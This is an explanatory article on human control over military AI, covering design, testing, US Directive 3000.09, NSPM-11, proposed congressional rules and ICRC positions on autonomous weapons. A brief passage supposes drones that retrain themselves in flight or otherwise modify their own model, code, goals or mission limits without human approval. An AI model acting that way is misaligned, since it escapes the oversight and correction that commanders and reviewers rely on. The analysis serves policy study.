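# Human control over the design and modification of military AI systems

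## What people decide about a military AI system before and after it is fielded

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use to recognise objects, analyse intelligence, plan operations or control weapons. Most of the debate about human control concerns two kinds. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions, but does not itself use force. People choose the purpose of these systems and train, limit, test, approve and later change them. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether those choices amount to control over the force that results, and about who is accountable when that force is unlawful.

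Suppose a drone flies along a road, recognises armoured vehicles with a camera and attacks them. The same recognition software could be used for decision support or in an autonomous weapon. The system is decision support if the software only marks vehicles on a screen and an operator picks the one to strike. It is an autonomous weapon if the drone picks the vehicle, even when the operator has told it in advance to attack only one model of tank. Under *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, a model of tank is a class of targets, while a particular formation of tanks can count as a target that an operator has selected.

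### Purpose, data and labels

Lists of the stages in a system's life cycle vary. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) name ten, from pre-design to decommissioning. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), lists nine and names the people mainly involved at each. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled it with 49 participants from military, technical, legal and political fields. The order of the stages matters more than their number because early choices narrow the later ones.

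Political and strategic decision-makers first decide that the drone will hunt armoured vehicles and not artillery or people. They also decide over what terrain it will operate, whether it will strike targets or only recommend them, and how long it may serve before someone must retest it. The AutoPractices Project wants these limits put in writing at this stage, along with the uses for which AI is unsuitable. Engineers then choose hardware to match. A commander cannot later order a night search if the engineers fit only a daylight camera, and an operator cannot call the drone back during enemy jamming unless someone asked for a radio link that works under those conditions.

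Next, developers gather pictures, and people label each one "armoured vehicle" or "not". Whoever writes the labelling instructions has to decide whether an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out tank or a police carrier counts. These decisions have legal weight, yet the person making them may do so years before any attack and may work for a contractor. The armed forces are often involved too. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that the user of a machine-learning system, unlike the buyer of ordinary software, has knowledge and control of the training data. The choice of pictures also limits where the drone will work. The AutoPractices Project warns against assuming that a system trained mainly on data from one region will function as intended elsewhere.

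Some of these choices become permanent by accident. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an invented targeting system through the planning steps of the Pentagon's software-buying rules. Their system combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator. Beside it they ran an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps. The rules served the flight planner well enough. For the targeting system, they did not clearly require anyone to record where the training data came from, how accurate the labels had to be, or which version of the data went into which model. An office could therefore field a working system and find later that it cannot practically retrain it. (One author, who has worked in defence acquisition, made all the ratings, so these are an expert's judgements and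 not measurements.)

### How a trained model differs from written rules

A programmer could try to write the recognition rule by hand, such as "an object longer than six metres with tracks and a turret is a tank." Anyone who reads the rule can see why it fails on a tank whose turret is under a tarpaulin, and can correct it.

A trained model's rule comes from training rather than from a person writing it. Designers choose the model, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose the examples and an objective, which is a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For each picture, the drone's model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. A common objective sets the error at −ln *p* when the label is "armoured vehicle" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not. For a real tank, a score of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives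 about 2.3. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average error, and repeats this many times.

People shape a trained model's behaviour without specifying it. A model trained to recognise tanks may respond to tracks and turrets, or to the mud that happened to surround the tanks in its training pictures, and reading its parameters will not readily show which. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe the same shift across the history of automation, from fixed rules with predictable results to decisions that systems derive from data, often opaquely.

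In training, designers can penalize mistaking a bus for a tank ten times as heavily as missing a tank. They also set the threshold, such as 0.95, above which the drone may attack. The threshold is easy to change after fielding, but changing the parameters usefully requires retraining with data that someone must have kept.

### Limits, tests and approval

Engineers build limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks around the trained model. The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), lists these four together. Some of these limits are firmer than others. "No attack outside this rectangle" is a written rule that a programmer can check line by line, though an enemy can still defeat it by falsifying the drone's satellite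 position. "Armoured vehicles only" depends on how well the trained model recognises armoured vehicles.

The limits serve three duties in international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

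Designers can do more in advance to meet some legal duties than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), compares a tank, which is a military object by its nature, with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and then returns to carrying passengers. The tank is a much safer target for an autonomous weapon because it is far less likely to have become a civilian object by the time of the strike. Deciding in advance to target armoured vehicles therefore partly addresses distinction, but it does very little for proportionality, which depends on who is near the tank at the time of the strike.

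Next, systems engineers and computer scientists test the drone with legal and ethical advisers. They can send it back or advise against fielding it. Lugo and Davis examined the guidance on five concerns and rated it "explicit" for testing but only "partial" for data, cybersecurity and traceability, life-cycle management, and human oversight. Even for testing, though, the advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents, and an office that overlooks them may test the drone as if it were a flight planner, with fixed cases and fixed answers. The drone will face any conditions left out of the tests for the first time in combat.

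Before a weapon is fielded, lawyers and senior officials approve or refuse it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. United States policy also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Once a weapon is approved, the question of whether to have it is settled for the people who will use it.

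### Fielding and use

Commanders receive the finished drone and decide where to send it. According to an article in Just Security, they set the constraints of each mission, train their units, oversee updates and the testing of deployed systems, and, if necessary, arrange legal reviews of substantially altered ones. An operator then launches the drone. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, endorses a description in which, after launch, the operator neither chooses nor knows the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The operator can still abort the strike if the designers provided a way to do so, the communications link holds and there is time.

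An analysis from the Hoover Institution concludes that people have the most control during political decision-making and early research, and that the system is most autonomous when it is used. This seems right as a description of how many options are open, but people know more about the circumstances of use at the later stage, when they have fewer options. For example, the officials who could have chosen any weapon knew nothing about the road where a drone is being used that day, while the commander may know the road well but has to take the drone as it is.

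After the mission, reports go back to developers and decision-makers, who can keep the drone in service, pause it, update it or retire it. People can therefore revisit some of their earlier choices once the drone is fielded, but it can also change in ways that nobody chose.

### Four kinds of change

A larger share of the drone's attacks can hit the wrong vehicles if its surroundings change, even if the drone itself stays the same. Suppose it recognises every tank but mistakes one civilian lorry in a thousand for a tank. On a road with ten lorries for every tank, about one attack in a hundred hits a lorry. If the front moves and the road now carries two thousand lorries for every tank, two attacks in three hit one. New camouflage or a first snowfall can have a similar effect by changing how vehicles look. Engineers call this kind of decline in performance "drift". Tradewind AI's *Overview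 of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), calls for continuous monitoring for sources of drift and for changes in operational context.

People can also retrain or reprogram the drone. Moving the edge of the permitted area changes one written rule. Adding winter pictures and training again is a bigger step, because training can adjust parameters throughout the model and so alter how the drone performs in summer as well. The AutoPractices Project therefore asks for new reviews and tests whenever the training data or the system's architecture changes. It is less clear who must act and when. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's guidance only partly specifies how much performance may fall before somebody has to retrain the system.

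When a military AI system learns in the field, no developer is involved at the moment it changes. A drone that learns this way would adjust its own parameters based on what it encountered on each flight, so a hundred identical drones could become a hundred slightly different ones, none quite the same as the drone that testers examined. The AutoPractices Project expects such systems to behave more unpredictably and asks for extra safeguards, including closer monitoring during operation. The alternative is a frozen model, whose parameters cannot change during use.

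Finally, AI can write or alter the code of the drone or its successor. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) describes a civilian method in which coding agents, AI programs that write and modify software, work through a whole phase of development without human approval of each action, while developers inspect and correct the specifications, tests and results. The method does not depend on the software being civilian, so an engineer on the drone project could approve a new navigation program without having written any of its code and after reading only some of it.

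Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own model, code, goals or mission limits without a person approving it. A drone that retrains itself in flight and keeps the result has modified itself. An update that a coding agent drafts and an engineer approves is not self-modification, even if the engineer barely understands it.

### Three phrases for human control

Diplomats and campaigners use three competing terms for the role people must keep in military AI systems. The campaigners' term is "meaningful human control," which Human Rights Watch (2025) has consistently called for. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. They also credit the concept to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who published their account of it in 2018.

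The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each engagement.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from the United Nations talks. The July 2024 draft still used "involvement and judgement". In a United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate supports the wording that includes "control" as a "pragmatic compromise" and calls the term "meaningful human control" vague.

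None of the phrases specifies the step at which people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, asked delegates in 2025 whether direct control is always necessary while a system selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise it beforehand in some situations.

Suppose the drone destroys a civilian lorry. People chose its targets, labelled its training images, set its threshold and sent it down that road. Investigators can trace those decisions if somebody kept records, and legal obligations fall on the states and individuals involved, not on the machine. But the decisions do not show that any of those people intended the strike, could have foreseen it, or still had the means to prevent it. This leaves open how much control and responsibility people have because they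 made the drone.

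## The view that design, testing and command keep humans in control

The United States government holds that people can control an autonomous weapon through the decisions they make before it selects a target. Designers build in its limits, testers check them, senior officials approve the weapon, and a commander decides where to send it. Someone who takes this view would say that the drone was under human control when it destroyed the civilian lorry, though people may have controlled it badly. If they did, the remedy would be better design, better testing or a more careful commander.

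### Why decisions made in advance might be enough

Supporters point out that a weapon acts within limits that people set. The drone looks for armoured vehicles inside one rectangle for forty minutes because people chose those limits. An artillery commander who orders fire on a crossroads does not approve the landing point of each shell, but people still consider the commander in control. The comparison is imperfect because a shell does not choose between a tank and a bus. Supporters can answer that the ability to choose is an improvement, because the drone can hold its fire if it finds only a bus, while a shell hits whatever is at the crossroads.

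They also argue that careful design can make force more exact than a hurried operator can. An operator under fire may have a few seconds and a poor picture to tell a tank from a lorry, while the drone's designers have months to try different thresholds on thousands of pictures, ask lawyers about the armoured ambulance, and choose a cautious setting for places where civilians live. The drone then applies the same threshold on every flight. With no crew at risk, it can also fly closer for a better look or give up an attack.

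The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes a short version of this claim, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians." It cites no evidence, and the claim could easily be true of one system and false of another. For the drone, the useful test would be to compare its errors with those of human operators on the same road.

Requiring a person to approve each engagement would also have drawbacks. If forty enemy drones approach a base at once, an operator who has to approve every shot will probably run out of time. An enemy can also jam the radio link that carries the approval. Supporters would rather have people decide in advance what the weapon may shoot at, and then let it work at its own speed.

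A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself." On this view, a commander who sends the drone down a crowded road cannot blame its model for the result.

Other governments have taken similar positions. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined the United States in submitting draft articles to the United Nations talks. The seven based their proposed prohibitions and precautions on existing humanitarian law and did not ask for a person to approve each engagement.

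### What Directive 3000.09 asks of designers

The fullest statement of this view in official rules is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to take part in each decision to use force. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system and was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

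The 2023 directive does not require the Pentagon to keep a person in the loop when it uses autonomous systems, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that pick their own targets. But the official who spoke to NOTUS also cited the directive for the claim that the Pentagon has always kept a person "in the loop" when using such systems.

The central duty is to design weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the directive does not define "appropriate." Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. This is reasonable, since a gun that defends a ship from missiles in open water needs less supervision than a drone searching for targets near a town. But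 it also means that nobody can tell from the standard whether a particular weapon meets it.

The rules on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If a headwind slows the drone and it finds a tank in the forty-first minute of a forty-minute mission, it must break off or get operator input, and if the enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off.

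This duty works well for limits that the drone can measure. It has a clock and a satellite receiver, so it can usually detect that it is late or outside its rectangle. It has no comparable instrument for detecting that a target it has classified as a tank, with a score of 0.97, is a lorry. In that case the software detects no breach of its limits, so nothing prompts the drone to stop or ask.

Designers must also let operators switch the weapon's functions on and off through clear procedures. The controls must show the system's status and which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a fielded system that behaves in unintended ways. These requirements do not guarantee that someone can stop a particular attack in time. The directive defines a separate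 category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let an operator step in before unacceptable damage occurs, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to that category.

Finally, the armed forces must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. How well such tests can predict a trained model's behaviour is a separate problem. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. It gives no number for "acceptable levels", so someone has to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

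### The two senior reviews

The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through the senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports these officials.

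Before development, the reviewers look mainly at plans. They check that the design allows human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also check that the way the weapon picks targets and the plan for using it together account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Test plans must exist, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before the armed forces field a weapon, they must show the reviewers that its controls, training and tactics let people exercise judgment. Lawyers must have finished the legal review, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This last requirement implies that the reviews are not expected to catch every problem.

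The three officials see the weapon after many of the early choices that narrow later ones, though they can still refuse it. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. By then engineers may already have settled the drone's sensors and much of its design. A weapon that changes substantially after approval has to go through both reviews again.

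### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at objects and not at people;
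- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which can include some kinds of electronic attack.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for design, testing and legal review. Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) believed the cyber exclusion dated from 2012 and said the update had not changed it. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which may be the most important gap for human control, because software that only recommends targets can fall outside the rules even if its operator accepts every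 recommendation.

In cases of "urgent military need," the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver lifts only the senior review requirements, so the duties to design for human judgment and to conduct a separate legal review still apply.

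### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. The deadline was 3 September. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is still the one to use.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. In it, the White House complains that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also wants the revised directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not make clear whether an extra review by three senior officials would count as an unnecessary barrier or as a way to make adoption deliberate.

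It does define what it wants from military AI. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to take corrective action as needed. (Another rule, aimed at suppliers, forbids them to disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval.)

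Both definitions fit the view that people can exercise control in advance. Engineers steer the drone when they choose its training pictures and penalize one kind of mistake more heavily than another. The definition of controllability does not specify when corrective action must be possible. An operator who calls off an attack takes corrective action, but so does an engineer who watches the footage the next morning and raises the threshold. The engineer's correction comes too late for the lorry that was hit, but it may protect the next one.

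The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for certain obligations, and the ones it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Their responsibility for an unlawful strike has to come from other sources, chiefly the law of war and the directive's rule that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon it covers must comply with that law.

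### What Congress may put into law

The directive is only policy, so the department that wrote it can change it. For much of 2026, Congress considered whether to turn parts of it into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes this interest to growing unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy.

The main legislation is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. To meet that standard, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send adequate monitoring data to the people in charge, and keep records of the data and logic behind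 each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee also wanted to prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Parts of the bill go further than the directive, which counts supervision by an operator towards an exemption for defensive weapons but does not require it for autonomous weapons in general. If Congress made supervision and manual control general requirements, a drone built to hunt beyond radio range might be hard to make compliant, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted those requirements. Liang notes that the committee nonetheless largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

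The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left most of the detail to the department.

Individual members of Congress wrote their own proposals. The Senate committee adopted substantial portions of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, which Kelly had introduced as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) uses another phrase, "appropriate levels of human command responsibility." Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) changes the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the "or" would extend the definition to a missile that steers itself to a tank an operator has picked, which the Pentagon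 classes as semi-autonomous.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill negotiated between the two chambers. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it. The negotiators were free to keep, alter or drop the Senate committee's proposed rules on human judgment.

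### Weapons that never reach the review

Much of the directive's protection depends on a review that some weapons may never undergo. The deputy secretary can waive the review, or a weapon may qualify for an exemption. The most awkward case is a weapon that can act autonomously but doesn't count as autonomous under the directive, and so may not be reviewed at all.

Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets, and the company says they can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Some weapons can therefore operate autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Because the exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, one of this kind can skip the senior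 review. The directive forbids commanders from later using it autonomously without approval. But this is only a written rule, and a unit that has lost its radio links in battle will have a strong reason to break it.

The line is also hard to find in practice when an operator has selected a whole formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected or are now choosing targets themselves. If they are choosing targets, the weapon should have gone through the senior review.

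The directive calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but it does not require the Pentagon to publish its exemptions, its waivers or the number of reviews it has held. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it has not. The absence of reports is equally consistent with a strict review that rejects weapons and with programmes that are officially classed as semi-autonomous and never apply for review.

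Defenders can reply that the prospect of a review can change what people build, even if no review takes place. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. A programme manager who believed that had a good reason to leave target selection with an operator, and in that case a lack of reviews would be a sign that the policy was working. This effect may have weakened since. The Arms Control Association judged that the 2023 revision was meant to make it easier to advance such weapons by clarifying the review process, and experts told Breaking Defense that it added helpful explanations without major new limits.

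Defenders can also point out that the exemptions are narrower than they sound. A person still chooses the targets of semi-autonomous weapons, and the exempt defensive weapons fire only at objects and under supervision. This argument seems persuasive for a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, but less so for a drone whose software could do everything without its operator.

The waiver is harder to defend. It leaves the decision with a senior, identifiable person, which fits the emphasis on command. But the case for control in advance is that months of careful work can substitute for a human decision at the moment of the strike. A waiver lets the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon without the senior check on that work, and in wartime, when the people using the weapon are also likely to be most hurried. The Senate committee's repository of failures and near misses might test the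 view better than another definition of judgment would, because it would show the Pentagon how often weapons went wrong after people had approved them.

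## The view that control must be exercised when force is used

The ICRC, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, a founding member of that campaign, worry about weapons that work as designed as well as those that go wrong. A drone can strike exactly the kind of vehicle people chose for it and still break the law because of how someone is using the vehicle that day. They conclude that a person who knows the circumstances has to judge each attack.

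These groups want human control to start at launch and continue, where possible, until the weapon stops. They do not require a person to trigger every strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. That person must therefore judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and time in which it is active.

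### Why the law needs a judgment about a particular attack

The laws of war bind people, and Additional Protocol I accordingly places its duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Article 36 (2016) points out that a machine programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process rather than applying a legal rule, and a commander has to judge whether that process will produce lawful results. Under the Protocol, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A designer working months earlier cannot complete this test because those circumstances do not exist yet.

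Article 36 infers that a machine may not set its own objective, and that it may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. This argument does not depend on what machines can recognise, so it would still apply if the software improved.

This view depends on the meaning of "attack", which is a weakness. One attack can include several strikes on several targets. If a month-long search across a province counted as a single attack, one judgment at the start would cover all of it. The advocacy group Article 36 fears that autonomy will stretch the term in this way, and that national weapon reviews will then apply the looser meaning. The ICRC treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but acknowledges that others disagree. Existing law therefore seems to support the principle without settling how much one judgment can cover, and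 this gap is a large part of the case for a treaty.

### A target that is lawful in March and unlawful in June

Suppose an enemy army requisitions a town's white utility lorries in March to carry soldiers to the front. Lawyers confirm that the lorries are military objectives while the army uses them this way, and the designers add the model to the drone's list of targets. By June the army has returned the lorries, and the commander launches the drone on a day when families are leaving the town in them. The drone's camera detects a white lorry, and the software correctly identifies it as the listed model, with a score of 0.97.

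The lorries pose the same problem as the troop-carrying bus in the ICRC's example. The ICRC also warns that a weapon set to attack repurposed utility trucks has a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. More training pictures would not help, because the lorry looks the same in both months.

The commander in June is better placed than the designer in March, but the commander's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose the road is empty at launch and civilian vehicles then arrive at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one appears within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120), or about 8% for a ten-minute mission and 28% for a forty-minute one. If the search area doubles and the traffic doubles with it, the forty-minute figure rises to 49%. Article 36 likewise argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer operation mean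 less control.

### What the three groups ask for

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for two bans and for limits on all other autonomous weapons. The aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. It is unclear how much this ban would prohibit. Some passages in the ICRC's longer paper single out machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation, which would cover a drone that learns in flight. But its final recommendations name weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, which might also include a drone with a frozen model. States would have to settle which of these weapons the treaty bans.

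The second ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds, but sensor data can look much the same whether the soldier is laying down a rifle or preparing to fire it. Some states read a white flag as surrender, while others read it as a request to talk. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* would ban these weapons "even when used with human control", on the ground that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects. This objection is moral, so it would still apply if a machine recognised surrender better than a soldier does.

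All other autonomous weapons would face the ICRC's limits. These have hardened over time. An earlier recommendation, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, proposed limits on target type "such as" restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature, while the current text says "only" those objects. Most of the demands require something from designers as well as from the people who use the weapon:

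| Demand | What designers must do | What users must do |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Build a system whose effects people can predict and explain | Refuse to launch where they cannot predict its effects |
| No targeting of people | Leave people out of the target profiles | Never turn the weapon on people |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Restrict profiles to tanks, radars, warships and the like | Choose a profile that fits the mission |
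| Limits on time, area and number of strikes | Build in limits that users can set and that hold | Set them tightly enough to judge every possible strike |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Very little | Check the area, and expect it to change |
| Supervision and the power to intervene, as far as feasible | Provide displays, controls and a link, or a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism | Watch the weapon and stop it in time |

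Stop Killer Robots proposes another design rule, which would ban weapons whose permitted area, duration or target type could change during an operation without a person's approval.

Defenders of control in advance could accept much of the middle column, and Directive 3000.09 already limits time and area. But they disagree with the ICRC about the purpose of these limits. For the ICRC, the limits should make the situation simple enough for a person to judge, and that person must still judge it. The ICRC does not think a technical feature such as automatic deactivation satisfies the duty of precaution by itself. Only the demand that no civilians be present falls almost entirely on the user. It is also the one that would have saved the families in the lorries if the target list had stayed the same.

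### Does a person at the controls supply control?

According to Article 36, a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening, is not exercising control. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine's advice, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

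In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants did ten test rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. They gave an answer, then in most rounds received advice and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

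Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people most suggestible. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to consider the advice.

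Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with a matched public of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched a little over half as often as the matched public, although the article gives two sets of rates, 6.5% against 11.6% in the text and 14% against 23% in its tables. The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the source, switching in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the matched public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

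Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training helps, though they say they cannot prove it. There is a simpler possibility. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the matched public, and people who can do a task themselves have less need of advice. (Three years also separated the two surveys, and AI became much more familiar in that time.)

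Neither experiment resembles a night shift supervising a system that is almost always right, which may be the more dangerous case. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that reported people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving the drone's software could therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

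Accidents have happened both when operators relied on automated systems and when they rejected the systems' output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

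Checking targets is harder when a small staff handles many of them. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. A person may still approve every target, but there are far fewer people to notice when something is wrong.

These are strong reasons not to treat an operator's presence as proof of control. They also raise a problem for the ICRC's demand for supervision, which relies on a person noticing the lorry and stopping the drone. To do that reliably, the operator needs a view of the road that does not come only from the drone's classification, enough time to look, and the skill to identify vehicles unaided. Designers largely determine the view and the time available.

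### Speed, jamming and human error

Critics say that human judgment is too slow when missiles or massed drones are approaching. Stop Killer Robots (2020) replies that defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx gun react automatically but work within tight limits and fire at munitions rather than people. This answers the objection for a ship at sea but works less well for a city, because the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. A strict reading of that limit could rule out automatic missile defence of a city, so a treaty would probably need an exception or looser wording.

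For attacks, the ICRC replies that an army cannot choose a weapon too fast for anyone to stop and then plead that intervention was impossible. If a slower weapon was feasible and would have spared civilians, the law may require the army to use it.

The ICRC's position partly accommodates jamming, because it asks for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, and the other limits still apply. A drone that lost its link could therefore lawfully continue to operate against tanks in an area without civilians for a short time, but it could not search for lorries near a town. Armies would have to forgo some missions under these limits, and an enemy would learn which ones.

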